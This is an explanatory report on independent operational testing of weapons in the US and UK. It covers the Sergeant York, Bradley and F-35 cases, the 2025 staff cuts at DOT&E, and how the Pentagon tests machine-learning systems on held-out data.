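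New technology is already straining the safety system. The Defence Safety Authority (DSA) reported in 2026 that organisations in a hurry were accepting equipment that did not comply with the law, and that many new users of small drones knew little about aviation rules. It also described how the MAA gave one organisation a special clearance to test and field small drones quickly. This suggests regulation can be quick when the regulator and users work together early, though the DSA has an interest in presenting its work this way.

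### Comparison with the United States

The two countries differ most in who controls the tests. Neither the DSA's charter nor JSP 936 gives any British official a power like DOT&E's to approve operational test plans. Civil Service World's *Andy Start departs MoD after completing procurement restructure* reports that the main buying organisation and the defence science laboratory now belong to the same group within the ministry. Scientists in such a group can still give frank advice, but they have the same chief as the people whose purchases they may have to criticise.

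The DSA cannot easily fill this gap, because its job is to protect people and the environment, not to judge whether a weapon is effective. DOT&E could report that the drone was ineffective against decoys, but a British safety regulator might have no grounds to object if the drone flew safely.

British regulators can ground aircraft already in service, whereas DOT&E cannot withdraw a fielded weapon. In the United States, commanders and service officials make that decision. However, British regulators can act only on systems they are responsible for. The DSA has regulators for aviation, explosives and fire, among other fields, but none specifically for AI, so a faulty planning tool at a headquarters might not clearly be any regulator's responsibility.

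Britain's main accident inquiries are also more removed from the people involved than American ones. Only the DSA's service inquiries are convened by someone outside a military command, while the American services generally investigate their own accidents.

Britain and the United States have each published material of a kind that the other has not. Britain usually puts service inquiry reports online after removing sensitive details, but does not routinely publish non-statutory inquiries. The DSA's annual report is also public, though the charter requires the Director General to prepare it only for the ministry's leaders. Britain has no equivalent of DOT&E's annual reports, which were public until July 2026, and no duty to tell Parliament how a weapon performed in operational tests.

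## What have independent tests found, and did decisions change?

After independent testers reported serious faults, American officials cancelled the Sergeant York air-defence gun, redesigned the Bradley troop carrier and kept buying the F-35 fighter. These are among the best-documented cases, but all three weapons were expensive and controversial, so they are a poor sample of weapons in general. DOT&E's counts of its own verdicts cover far more systems, in much less detail.

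### The Sergeant York gun

In the late 1970s the US Army wanted a gun that could fight alongside its tanks and shoot down helicopters and ground-attack aircraft. The Sergeant York, also known as DIVAD, was a pair of radar-directed 40 mm guns on an existing tank chassis. The Army planned to buy 614 for about $4 billion and to have the first in service within six and a half years.

To move that fast, the Army let two competing companies design the gun with little supervision and left much of the operational testing until after production had begun. It thought the risk acceptable because the companies had to use proven components and the contract fixed prices. But according to GAO's *Sergeant York* (1986), the components proved harder to combine than the Army had expected. The fixed prices also put pressure on officials, who had to place each order by a set date to get them, whatever the tests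 had shown. By the time Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger postponed further orders in September 1984, the Army had ordered 146 guns from the winning company, Ford Aerospace.

The gun then went through two large tests. In the developmental test, it met 141 of the 163 contract specifications that engineers checked. Some of the shortfalls were serious. The power and actuation system, for example, ran for 36 hours between failures instead of the required 260. But an official who saw only the total could have thought the gun was nearly finished. Ford's warranty covered only the specifications, so it did not protect the Army if the gun met them but performed badly in battle.

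The operational test ran from April to June 1985 and compared the Sergeant York with the Vulcan, the gun it was meant to replace. Testers staged 30-minute mock battles, 51 of which produced valid results. The Army had decided in advance that, to pass, the Sergeant York had to reduce friendly losses to air attack by 27 to 36% compared with the Vulcan.

Pilots playing the Soviet side could hover up to 6 km from their targets, and the gun had a range of 4 km. James Ambrose, the Under Secretary of the Army, complained to Stars and Stripes (1985) that no such gun could hit a helicopter at 6 km. The Army had argued that Soviet pilots could not hit anything from that distance either, especially among the hills and low cloud of Europe. Pentagon officials overruled the Army because they thought the Soviets already posed a threat at 6 km. The test could not settle this disagreement about Soviet capabilities,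 but the Army's objection did not affect the findings on reliability. The gun was available at most 64% of the time, against a requirement of 90%. The Army's own test agency estimated 33% when it included time spent waiting for supplies and paperwork.

Evaluators drew different conclusions from the same trials. The Army centre that made the first assessment thought 51 trials were too few and too varied, so it gave more weight to over 1,200 separate chances to engage an aircraft, and judged the gun ineffective. The Army's operational test agency used the trials, excluded some in which it thought the aircraft had posed no threat, and concluded that the gun had met the pass mark. In its official assessment, the Army then called the gun significantly better than the Vulcan and left out the agency's warning about the limits of the criteria. DOT&E agreed that the gun was an improvement, but found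 that the troops it defended still suffered heavy losses.

The Army's assessments became more favourable as they moved up the hierarchy, which looks suspicious. The Department of Defense replied that the later evaluators had more valid results and better technical analysis than the first. Even if that is true, Weinberger would have received a much more favourable account without DOT&E.

Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger accepted DOT&E's evaluation and cancelled the DIVAD anti-aircraft gun on 27 August 1985, after the Army had received 64. The Christian Science Monitor's *DIVAD gun gets the axe* (1985) reported him as saying that the gun offered only "marginal improvements" over existing weapons and that cancelling it would save $3 billion.

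The test was probably not the only reason Weinberger cancelled the gun. Time reported that Congress was pressing him to cut weak programmes, and quoted a congressional aide who thought the cancellation vital to his credibility with Congress. Congress had also made further funding conditional on his certifying that the gun met its contract specifications. Nobody can know whether he would have cancelled it without DOT&E's report, but the report made the gun much harder to defend.

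The department had already spent $1.8 billion by the time of the finding, according to Time. The Army had told Weinberger that it could build 263 guns for another $200 million, and the Los Angeles Times (1986) found that ending the contracts was likely to cost about as much. The $3 billion saving was therefore relative to the full planned purchase. Compared with stopping at 263 guns, cancellation may have saved very little on production, though if the Army had built those guns, it would also have had to operate and repair them, and they often broke down.

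The Army used a similar approach for the Multiple Launch Rocket System and fielded it in about six years, so speed alone does not explain the Sergeant York's failure. The rocket system was a simpler weapon, with no radar and no need to hit moving targets, and its schedule included an operational test before full production. GAO recommended that future accelerated programmes do enough testing to reveal major shortcomings before initial production. It later closed the recommendation as not implemented because the Sergeant York programme had ended, and planned to examine later programmes one by one.

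### The Bradley and the choice of where to shoot

The infantry version of the Bradley carried up to nine soldiers, along with 25 mm ammunition and anti-tank missiles. Its armour could stop rounds of up to 14.5 mm, but a more powerful weapon could pierce it, set off the ammunition and kill everyone inside. To find out how likely this was, the Army had to fire at real vehicles.

GAO's *Bradley Vehicle* (1986) concluded that the first phase of the Bradley's live-fire tests did not realistically show how vulnerable the vehicle was. The Army had set conditions that made the Bradley look safer and had left expected casualties out of its results. The official who monitored the tests reported that the Army had avoided catastrophic losses by aiming away from critical areas. According to the Los Angeles Times editorial *Hopeless Hardware*, the Army's head of research and development acknowledged that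 testers had known of places where one shot would destroy the vehicle.

Testers can reasonably choose where to aim, because test vehicles are scarce and destroying one in a predictable way teaches them little. Shots that represent the hits expected in combat give a fairer estimate of what would happen to a crew, but may waste vehicles on results that nobody doubted. GAO's *Live Fire Testing* (1987) described this as a conflict between efficiency and avoiding bias, and argued that the two sides could not agree on how to select shots until they had decided which mattered more. In the Bradley tests, carefully aimed shots could not show how many soldiers were likely to die, which was what Congress most needed to know.

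The dispute halted the testing in 1986. Congress then used the defence act for fiscal 1987 to order new live-fire and operational tests and to have the department compare two improved designs. The Army's version had extra armour, a liner to catch fragments that break off inside the hull, and ammunition moved to less exposed places. The Office of the Secretary of Defense favoured a version that carried its fuel and missiles on the outside. The dispute also helped to produce a permanent requirement, in the same act, for realistic live-fire testing of new weapons.

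The new tests had weaknesses too. GAO's *Bradley Vehicle Test Plans* (1987) found that the testers would fire too few rounds from some likely enemy weapons to get statistically significant results. The operational tests included no helicopters and no enemy force made up mainly of armoured vehicles.

The Army changed the Bradley anyway, as GAO official Gebicke (1987) described in *Army's Modifications To Improve the Bradley Fighting Vehicle's Survivability, Reliability, and Performance*. It chose a design close to its own test version, with a fragment liner, safer ammunition storage, and mountings for reactive armour, which explodes outwards to weaken an incoming warhead. The Army planned to include these features in about 3,200 Bradleys still to be built and add them to many older ones. It expected the changes to cost $1.6 billion over the vehicles' lifetime.

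The chosen design also had heavier steel plates than either test vehicle. It weighed 65,000 pounds, compared with about 60,000 for the test vehicles and 50,000 for the original. The Bradley was supposed to swim across rivers, but when Gebicke testified, nobody had tested whether the improved design could do so at its new weight.

The improvements also took time to reach the troops. When the ground war against Iraq began in 1991, 834 of the 1,730 Bradleys in deployed units were the new high-survivability model, according to GAO's *Performance of Bradley and Abrams*. The rest, slightly more than half, were older models, five years after the Army's critics had won the argument about testing.

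### The F-35 and its software

The F-35 is a fighter built in three versions for the US Air Force, Navy and Marine Corps. Its programme office and DOT&E had disagreed for years about how serious the aircraft's problems were. Before the Air Force and Navy versions entered service, the office said that one critical annual report contained "no surprises" and that the problems were "manageable". Christopher Bogdan, then the programme's director, complained that DOT&E had not given enough credit to the work under way to solve them, as Air & Space Forces Magazine reported.

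The F-35's initial operational test had to show how the aircraft would perform against modern air defences. No open-air range could safely and realistically reproduce enough of them at once, so the testers added trials in the Joint Simulation Environment, a facility in Maryland where pilots fly missions from F-35 cockpits against many simulated threats. DOT&E's *Director's Introduction* calls this facility critical to an adequate test. The simulation's results depend on how accurately it models the aircraft and the enemy, so the department must check the models against live data before testers can rely on them.

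The test ended in September 2023, and DOT&E reported in February 2024. The under secretary responsible for acquisition approved full-rate production in March, after the report, as the law requires, but the services already had hundreds of F-35s. The under secretary also ordered the programme to manage the new engine work and a large package of upgrades, called Block 4, as separate subprogrammes. DOT&E's *F-35 Lightning II*, in its fiscal 2025 report, gives this sequence but not the initial test's verdict, so it does not show whether any particular finding influenced the decision.

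Software tests can quickly become out of date. The pilots in the 2023 simulation flew an early version of the aircraft's Block 4 software. In February 2024, the month of DOT&E's report, the operational test team stopped testing a later version because it was unstable and had critical faults. The programme had planned three iterations of that version and needed at least thirteen. During fiscal 2025 the testers wrote 17 deficiency reports about it, six of them in the most severe category. Many of the reports concerned functions that had worked in earlier versions. DOT&E could not judge whether the new software was effective in combat, because there had been too little adequate testing.

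The department meanwhile bought a newer model of the jet in large numbers despite poor test results. This model has the TR-3 upgrade, which includes new main computers, memory and cockpit displays. Developmental testers found so many problems that the programme delayed deliveries and put finished aircraft into storage. Engineers then made the software more stable by switching off some combat functions that older F-35s already had. The programme office, the services and the manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, agreed to start deliveries with this reduced software.

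By the end of September 2025 the US services had received 158 TR-3 jets. None was capable of combat, and no dedicated operational test of the model had taken place. Officials knew about the problem when they accepted the aircraft, so testing had not failed to reveal it. Accepting them may still have been reasonable, because a squadron may be able to train with such jets and stopping a production line is expensive.

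### Results from less famous programmes

In fiscal 2025, DOT&E found that a new Navy radar jammer, the Next Generation Jammer Mid-Band, performed at least as well as its predecessor against the threats on the test ranges. But it judged the new jammer unsuitable for operations, mainly because it was unreliable.

FlightGlobal, which reported the jammer findings, also reported that a new anti-radar missile succeeded in only one of its three tests that year. The Navy plans to declare the missile ready for its first units early in fiscal 2027, and DOT&E expects the initial operational test to begin only after that. Aircrews could therefore have the missile before independent testers have evaluated it.

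Other weapons work as promised. In June 2025 the Air Force dropped 14 Massive Ordnance Penetrators, 30,000-pound bombs for destroying deep bunkers, on Iranian nuclear sites. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Testing Shows Progress on Key Air Force Missiles and Bombs*, DOT&E reported that the bombs hit their aimpoints and worked as intended, and it removed the weapon from its oversight list. Successful programmes attract fewer investigations than failed ones, so a history based on GAO reports and newspaper stories probably makes weapons look worse than they are.

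### How often systems fall short

DOT&E's annual totals are less affected by this bias because they include every system for which the office reached a verdict. The table compares fiscal 2025 with the previous nine years. "Met" means DOT&E judged the system fully effective, suitable or survivable.

| Quality | Met, fiscal 2016–24 | Met, fiscal 2025 | Partly met, fiscal 2025 | Not met, fiscal 2025 |
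|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operational effectiveness | 89 of 167 (53%) | 4 of 11 (36%) | 4 | 3 |
| Operational suitability | 77 of 159 (48%) | 3 of 13 (23%) | 2 | 8 |
| Survivability | 40 of 132 (30%) | 6 of 12 (50%) | 2 | 4 |

Over the nine earlier years, about half of the systems were fully effective and slightly fewer were suitable, though the department had often spent years developing them. The drop in the share of effective systems in fiscal 2025 may not be a trend, because two more effective systems would have put that year's share slightly above the earlier one.

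The totals also leave out how serious each failure was. A fighter that cannot defeat its main threat counts the same as a radio that fails in some conditions. The common problems DOT&E lists include immature software, poor reliability, weak networks, vulnerability to cyberattack, designs that are awkward for operators, and insufficient training.

But the totals count verdicts, which do not show who found a fault first. The programme office may already have known from developmental tests that an engine was unreliable. The *Director's Introduction* claims that realistic conditions "routinely reveal new vulnerabilities and failure modes", but gives no number. To measure what independent testing adds, researchers would need to compare the faults found in each operational test with the programme's earlier records, then check which faults the programme fixed before fielding. A rough comparison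 is possible for one weapon, the Sergeant York, which passed 86% of its specification checks and then failed in mock battles.

Tests are often incomplete. DOT&E assessed the adequacy of testing in 26 evaluations in fiscal 2025 and judged it fully adequate in 16, partly adequate in six and inadequate in four. In some cases the services had fielded equipment early without an operational test, or the version tested differed from the one troops would receive. The proportions in each category were similar over the previous nine years. A system with no reported fault may therefore not have been tested adequately.

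### What DOT&E has published about AI

The summary of DOT&E's fiscal 2025 report does not count AI-enabled systems separately, so readers cannot use its figures to compare them with other equipment. The report includes entries on unmanned aircraft, such as the Navy's carrier-based MQ-25 Stingray and the small drones that the Army plans to launch from other aircraft. But an unmanned aircraft may rely on a remote pilot or fixed instructions, so its success or failure may not reveal much about machine learning.

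Where the overview discusses AI and autonomy directly, it mainly describes what testers lack. DOT&E wants a credible simulated range where testers can run an autonomous system's real software and hardware in realistic conditions. It also wants test ranges where several unmanned systems can operate together safely, with instruments to record their effect on the mission. The office completed a report for the Senate Armed Services Committee on how to test whether AI systems survive attack, but the annual summary lists the report without giving its findings.

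DOT&E also says testers need more expertise in software integration and data analysis to measure the performance and risks of AI-enabled systems. After the recent staff cuts, it plans to study which skills the department's test workforce still has.

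## Does independent testing delay weapons, and what followed the 2025 cuts?

In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered DOT&E cut to 30 civilian posts. In November he promised to remove "excessive testing oversight" as part of an overhaul of how the United States buys weapons. The evidence indicates that independent tests seldom cause much delay themselves, although both decisions rest on the assumption that they do. Tests do often reveal faults late, when fixing them is expensive.

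### The reformers' case

In December 2025 GAO noted that 79 major American weapons programmes were expected to take about 12 years on average to deliver a first capability. The average was 10 years in 2019, shortly before the department rewrote its acquisition rules to emphasise speed.

In a speech at the National War College on 7 November 2025, Hegseth argued that an "85% solution" in the hands of troops today is far better than an unachievable perfect one still in testing (Rev transcript, *Hegseth at National War College*). The Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, published a similar argument that falling behind is now the greater risk in buying weapons, because China produces missiles, ships and drones quickly. According to that argument, the main risks when the United States had an uncontested lead in technology were overspending and moving faster than the forces could absorb.

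Waiting for better equipment can also harm soldiers. If a better helmet arrives two years late, soldiers wear the old one for two more years, and some may die of wounds that the new one would have prevented. Testers record every failure of the new helmet, but probably nobody counts these deaths, so an official who sees only the test results could be too cautious.

Reformers also complain that operational tests come too late. These tests usually need equipment from the first production runs, so testers may find a fault only after production has started and most of the development money is spent. The programme then has to pay for the repair, further tests and perhaps changes to equipment already built.

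The last complaint is that DOT&E duplicates work by reviewing plans that each service's own test agency has already reviewed. Service officials told GAO that final approval could take too long, and that DOT&E's senior staff sometimes rejected plans that its working-level staff had accepted. The Army wanted to reuse old live-fire data for a new bridge-laying vehicle built on the Abrams tank chassis, but DOT&E refused because the crew size, centre of gravity and other features had changed.

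Some members of Congress shared these concerns. POGO's *Independent weapons testing comes under fire again* describes a House bill that required DOT&E to avoid unnecessarily delaying programmes or raising their costs. POGO objected that acquisition officials would use this language to press for weaker tests. Congress then directed GAO to find out to what extent DOT&E was causing such problems.

### GAO's review of disputes

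GAO's *DOD Operational Testing* (2015) covered the 454 programmes that DOT&E oversaw in fiscal years 2010 to 2014. GAO had no objective way to identify a serious dispute, so it asked the services' acquisition and test officials which programmes had had one. They named 42, or about 9%. These officials had good reason to mention their worst experiences, so they probably left out few serious disputes. But the count does not include the time programmes ordinarily spend negotiating with DOT&E.

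DOT&E rarely refused a plan outright. Over the five years, it approved 620 test plans and master plans and disapproved 14. One of the 14 was an old draft that a programme had submitted by mistake.

GAO then studied ten of the most serious disputes in detail. It found that DOT&E had raised valid concerns in all ten, though service officials thought some of its demands were excessive or unaffordable. Most of the disputes ended, or seemed likely to end, in DOT&E's favour with limited effects on cost and schedule, but three had larger consequences.

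One dispute concerned a new version of the Navy's DDG-51 destroyer. DOT&E wanted to put its radar and combat system on an unmanned ship, so that testers could fire fast, manoeuvring missiles at it from close range without endangering a crew. The Navy preferred to combine results from a crewed ship, an existing test ship and land sites. The unmanned ship would have added an estimated $320–470 million, although DOT&E thought the Navy could recover about $230 million by reusing the equipment. DOT&E argued that earlier tests with an unmanned ship had revealed faults that safer tests could not have found.

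In the F-35 dispute, DOT&E said the test ranges could not reproduce modern air defences. A department study found the same, and the Secretary of Defense provided about $491 million for better equipment. The money came from outside the F-35 programme and also paid for tests of other systems, so only part of it was a cost of testing the F-35.

The dispute over the aircraft carrier Gerald R. Ford was mainly about time. In 2007 the Navy agreed to set off explosives underwater near the ship to see whether its systems could survive the shock. It later decided to test the next carrier instead, which would have delayed the results by five to seven years. Testing the Ford before its first deployment could have delayed that deployment by one to six months, when the Navy already had fewer carriers than the law required. In May 2015 the Navy offered to test the Ford after its first deployment. DOT&E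 replied that the crew would then go to sea before anyone could find and fix many of the ship's weaknesses.

The smaller disputes also show why it is hard to blame a delay on one cause. The Enhanced Combat Helmet was meant to meet an urgent need, but its programme reported about 12 months of delay and $2 million in extra costs during testing. A new DOT&E standard for helmet tests contributed to both. However, the helmet failed a small-arms test in June 2012 after a manufacturing change had weakened it. Without the tests, troops might have received a worse helmet than the designers intended.

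DOT&E noticed that the Paladin self-propelled howitzer, as specified, would not protect its crew from threats in the places where the Army planned to use it. The Army responded by changing its plans so that the howitzer would drive only on cleared routes. DOT&E pointed to recent combat experience, and the under secretary for acquisition ordered the Army to develop armour for the underside. The first five armour kits were to cost $1.6 million, and testing them did not significantly change the test budget or schedule.

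Because GAO chose severe disputes, the ten cases cannot show what a typical programme loses to oversight. They suggest an upper range for those losses, which were limited in seven of the cases. Two earlier studies also suggest that losses are usually limited. An assessment that the Pentagon's acquisition chief commissioned in 2011 found no significant evidence that testers typically added unplanned requirements, costs or delays. In the same year, DOT&E examined 78 programmes and estimated that operational testing added about 1% to acquisition costs on average. That can still be a heavy burden for a programme office, because the office has to pay most of it within a few years.

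### Why programmes slip

DOT&E's *Reasons Behind Program Delays* (2014) examined 115 programmes on the oversight list that were about six months late or more. Most had several causes of delay, so the figures below add up to more than 115.

| Cause that contributed to the delay | Programmes |
|---|---|
| Performance problem found in testing | 87 |
| Funding, scheduling or management | 72 |
| Manufacturing, software development or integration | 61 |
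| Problem in carrying out a test | 26 |

All 26 programmes that had trouble carrying out a test also had at least one other cause of delay. DOT&E concluded that programmes are late because of the faults that tests reveal, not because of testing itself. This is plausible, but DOT&E was defending its own work. Its analysis does not show how many months of delay each cause added, and none of its categories specifically covers slow approval of test plans, which was one of the services' main complaints.

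The Navy had the most trouble carrying out tests, with problems in 16 of its 43 delayed programmes. Ships, targets or test equipment were often unavailable. More targets and better ranges would shorten such delays, but cutting the staff who review test plans would not.

The figures support the complaint about late discovery. In 49 of the 115 programmes, operational testing found a fault that contributed to the delay. For fiscal 2014, DOT&E estimated that about half of the effectiveness problems first found in operational tests could not have appeared in developmental testing, because they needed realistic combat conditions. The rest could presumably have been found earlier. Better developmental tests could therefore save time, but they require more testing at the start of a programme and don't replace the realistic tests at the end.

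To bring some of this work forward, DOT&E began requiring an operational assessment, a smaller trial of how a system is likely to perform in the field, before the decision to start production. It justified the requirement partly by pointing to the $58 billion the department had spent over two decades on programmes it later cancelled.

Weapons can also reach the troops when a production decision is late. Full-rate production of the Patriot PAC-3 air-defence system was at least 15 years behind schedule, but the Army kept buying missiles in two-year batches. The production decision for the MQ-9 Reaper drone came more than seven years late but did not affect deliveries.

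Patriot also shows that a weapon can be both useful and dangerous. In its 2002 operational test, it did not meet all its key requirements. In Iraq the next year, it did well against simple ballistic missiles, as the test had predicted, but its crews also shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three allied airmen. The Army then changed the software and tested each major new version with users.

### How leading companies test

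In its December 2025 review, GAO compared the Pentagon's testing policies with the methods of companies known for developing complex products quickly. These companies involve testers from the beginning and ask users for feedback throughout. They build a minimum viable product, a first version good enough to be useful, and improve it through repeated rounds of design and testing. They also use digital twins, which are virtual copies of a product, and digital threads, which connect its design and test data.

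GAO reviewed the department's and the services' rules and documents from eight programmes, and visited three test organisations. The rules for software and urgent purchases reflected some of these practices, but those for major and middle-tier programmes, which receive most of the money for weapons, largely did not.

Decisions made early in a programme can cause delays years later. In nearly half of the programmes GAO reviewed, officials said they had not asked testers for advice when they planned how to buy the system. If the contract does not give the government the manufacturer's data and models, testers have to obtain them afterwards. Air Force testers said this had sometimes taken an extra year of negotiation. Navy testers said programme managers had little incentive to contact them early, because many preferred to postpone testing while they dealt with technical problems.

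GAO said testing is often just the "canary in the coal mine". Officials start a programme with unrealistic assumptions about its cost and performance, and tests later show they were wrong. The tests then appear to cause a delay that was likely from the start.

GAO made 13 recommendations. It asked the Secretary of Defense and each of the three military departments to change their testing policies so that testers:

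- help write the acquisition strategy
- plan repeated tests that use digital twins and threads
- set up agreements for regular feedback from users.

The thirteenth was that the department's acquisition policy should require programmes to use the testers' advice.

The Pentagon accepted seven recommendations, accepted five in part and rejected one. The Army and the Air Force each accepted all three of theirs, though the Air Force argued that its existing policy already covered much of two of them. The department's testing officials agreed that testers should help with acquisition strategies, but said they could not require this until the acquisition officials changed their own policy, which those officials had agreed to do. The Navy also wanted to wait for that change before acting on two of its recommendations.

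The Navy rejected the recommendation on user agreements because programmes were already supposed to work with fleet operators under its policy. This answer was not very convincing, since GAO found in a later audit that the Navy did not involve fleet organisations in planning operational tests of new ships (ExecutiveGov, *GAO Urges Navy to Improve Operational Testing Processes, Infrastructure for New Vessels*).

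The GAO review is also limited because it compared documents and did not measure whether programmes that followed the companies' practices delivered weapons sooner. GAO did not provide the estimate of costs and savings that the Pentagon asked for. Companies can test a product with paying customers, which is harder with a missile that has to work on its first use in combat.

In a written reply in November 2025, the month of Hegseth's speech, the Pentagon and the Navy complained that GAO had unfairly described testing as a cause of delay. GAO changed its wording to make clear that delays have several causes, including problems that programmes discover late. The Pentagon was therefore defending its testers while Hegseth was promising to reduce their oversight.

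### The November 2025 overhaul

Hegseth announced the overhaul at the National War College on 7 November. The Department of War's *Secretary of War Announces Acquisition Reform* lists three memorandums and a strategy that set out the changes. The department renamed its buying system the Warfighting Acquisition System. New portfolio acquisition executives would be able to move money between programmes and give up some performance to deliver on time. Hegseth also cancelled the old process for approving requirements, which took place long before any operational test. He said it often took more than 300 days for a single document.

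Hastings (2026), in *Discussion on Hegseth memo*, quotes the main memorandum as making speed "our organizing principle". Under its *Acquisition Transformation Strategy*, the Department of War wants fewer "bureaucratic test managers" and more people who carry out tests, and it plans to invest in test equipment, ranges and staff. The under secretary for research and engineering had 180 days to propose ways to streamline test requirements, according to the law firm Venable (2025).

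The investment in ranges addresses a real cause of delay, as the Navy's shortage of ships and targets for testing shows. The same evidence gives less support for reducing oversight. The two aims could also conflict, because a service with more testers and fewer outside reviewers might run more trials under conditions that favour its own programme.

Hegseth summarised the approach: "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." Acquisition risk is the chance that a programme wastes money or delivers less than it promised. Operational risk is the danger that troops face in combat, including from lacking equipment they need. Accepting a less complete weapon can be sensible if the older equipment is much worse.

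But if a drone's navigation fails under jamming and nobody has tested for that, the first unit to meet a jammer bears the risk. Commanders can work around a missing 15% if they know what it is, perhaps by keeping the drone away from jammers or sending an older aircraft. Realistic testing is one of the main ways they find out. So the argument for fielding imperfect weapons sooner is much stronger when independent testers have described the flaws.

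According to the Arms Control Association's *Pentagon, Congress Push Military Acquisition Changes*, the overhaul's success also depends on untested assumptions, such as the idea that competition can cure other problems in defence contracting.

### The cuts to DOT&E

Hegseth had reduced DOT&E's staff six months before he announced the wider plan. In the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), a memorandum of 27 May, he wrote that an internal review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that made it harder to get the best systems to troops quickly. He limited the office to 30 civilians, including at most one senior executive, and 15 military staff. Within seven days, the other civilians were to receive layoff notices and all contractor support was to end. Hegseth expected to save more than $300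 million a year.

The process took longer than that. Military Times reported that DOT&E issued six rounds of layoff notices between June and October 2025, before a temporary budget law paused layoffs across the government in November. By January 2026 the office had 45 authorised civilian posts, 50% more than Hegseth's limit. The recovery was uneven, as these GAO figures show.

| Part of DOT&E | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
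|---|---|---|---|
| Front office | 17 | 7 | 7 |
| Air warfare | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Naval warfare | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| Space and strategic warfare | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| Land and expeditionary warfare | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| Cyber assessment programme | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Unassigned | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| **Total** | **89** | **30** | **45** |

The cyber programme recovered almost all its posts, while the group for land weapons had about a quarter of its earlier number.

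Press accounts give higher starting figures than this total of 89. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) reported 126 civilian posts, 106 of them filled. The figure of 126 also comes from GAO's audit, but GAO's table has no row for the directorate for strategic initiatives, policy and emerging technologies, which the reorganisation abolished. That directorate's posts may account for much of the gap between 89 and 126.

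A defence official gave a third figure in Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025). The official counted 94 people, 82 civilians and 12 military staff, and described the cut as more than 50%. That percentage fits a cut from 94 to the new limit of 45, which also includes military staff. For civilian posts alone, the initial cut was 66% if the office started with 89, or 76% if it started with 126.

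DOT&E also gave its deputy directors' duties to action officers, the lower-ranking staff who assess individual programmes, on top of their existing work. The deputy directors had been senior executives, roughly equal in standing to a two-star general when they dealt with the services. An action officer who tells a general that a test is inadequate now has less authority behind the objection.

### Fewer programmes under oversight

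The oversight list had between 237 and 266 programmes in each fiscal year from 2021 to 2024, then fell from 265 in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025. Staff cuts were one reason, but some programmes had also finished testing, merged or been cancelled, and DOT&E decided that others no longer needed its oversight. The effect of the reduction depends heavily on how many programmes left for each reason, because dropping an untested programme may do much more harm than dropping a finished one.

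DOT&E had reduced its coverage well before Hegseth's order. GAO counted 348 programmes on the list in 2010 and an average of 315 a year in the period that followed. The list shrank faster in 2025, and staff numbers fell even faster than the list. Before the cuts, the office had between two and three programmes for each authorised civilian post, depending on which starting figure is right. Afterwards it had nearly four, with 173 programmes and 45 posts.

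Action officers told GAO that they had received more programmes, programmes outside their expertise, or both. Electronic warfare was one of the gaps in expertise. GAO acknowledged that the reorganisation had streamlined some processes, but found that the remaining staff had more work than they could handle.

Middle-tier programmes already had the least oversight. Congress gave DOT&E $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 to watch more of them, but in February 2026 the office oversaw only 15 of about 110. Many of the others may be too small to need a second reviewer, and the service test agencies can still test them. But an overworked office can leave out middle-tier programmes more easily than major ones, which the law requires it to oversee. The November strategy aims to remove more bureaucracy and reporting from the middle-tier route.

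### The critics and the missing evidence

Senator Jack Reed, the senior Democrat on the Armed Services Committee, called the reorganisation "reckless and damaging" when Hegseth announced it. In August 2026 Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross wrote to Hegseth asking him to reverse it (Office of Senator Warren, 2026). They said the department had not given Congress any analysis to justify the cuts, and asked who had calculated the $300 million saving and how. They also asked for any studies by the Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's cost-cutting body, which the Pentagon had said was involved in the internal review. They added that the Pentagon and the services had not yet carried out any of GAO's 13 recommendations.

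According to the letter, the reorganisation cut DOT&E's budget by almost 80%. If the $300 million saving is correct, the office had cost a little under $400 million a year. The department spent $58 billion on cancelled programmes over two decades, an average of $2.9 billion a year, so the independent testing that was cut would need to prevent only about a tenth of such losses to cover its cost. Nobody has shown that it prevents that much, and the department has not shown that a smaller office will get useful weapons to troops sooner.

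Action officers told GAO that the cuts made it more likely that troops would receive weapons with "undocumented operational shortfalls". These officers know the work well, but they have an interest in a larger office. GAO itself concluded that the cuts limited how widely and deeply DOT&E could oversee testing. It did not identify any weapon that had reached troops with a hidden fault because of the cuts.

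The absence of such a case is weak evidence that the cuts were safe. GAO finished its audit only 13 months after Hegseth's order, and many weapons take years to go from testing to combat. With fewer testers, some faults may also go undiscovered until a unit runs into them in the field. Researchers could eventually compare failures in service between programmes that left the list early and similar ones that stayed on it, if the units using the weapons record what went wrong.

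## How is a military AI system tested, and how much can the tests show?

DOT&E issued the Pentagon's manual on operational testing of AI in December 2024, less than six months before Hegseth ordered the cuts to the office's staff. The Department of War's *DoW Manuals & Publications* still listed the manual in July 2026, with no changes. Under current guidance, testers check an AI model on data its developers have not seen, then test it inside the complete system with its operators, both on realistic missions and during service. These tests can find many faults, but ruling out rare errors takes thousands of independent trials, and an update or a move to a new region can make much of that evidence outdated.

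For developmental tests, programmes can use DoD's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025), which summarises four testing frameworks from CDAO. According to CSIAC (2025), a defence information centre, guidebooks give detailed advice on how to do what manuals require.

Both documents mainly concern machine learning. Developers show a model many examples and let a training procedure adjust its internal numbers, called parameters, until its answers fit. A model that recognises objects in images may have hundreds of millions of parameters, and nobody can read them and work out how the model will respond to a new picture. The manual does not apply to generative AI, such as large language models, or to reinforcement learning, where a model learns by trial and error. The department plans to add both when test procedures mature.

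### Tests on held-out data

A model can do well on its training examples by memorising them, so developers set aside part of their data, typically 10 to 30%, to test it on. The Department of Defense manual also requires an independent test set, which developers are not allowed to see and which must not share any items with their own data. It must represent the conditions of real use, and it includes unfamiliar examples and allows for erroneous ones.

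Training and test data are hard to keep separate. A camera on the reconnaissance drone may record 30 nearly identical frames a second. If one frame goes into the training data and the next into the test data, no item appears twice, but the test still partly measures what the model has memorized. DoD warns in its guidebook that a test set too similar to the training data shows little about how the model will perform in new conditions. It also warns against a test set so different that the model fails and the testers learn little.

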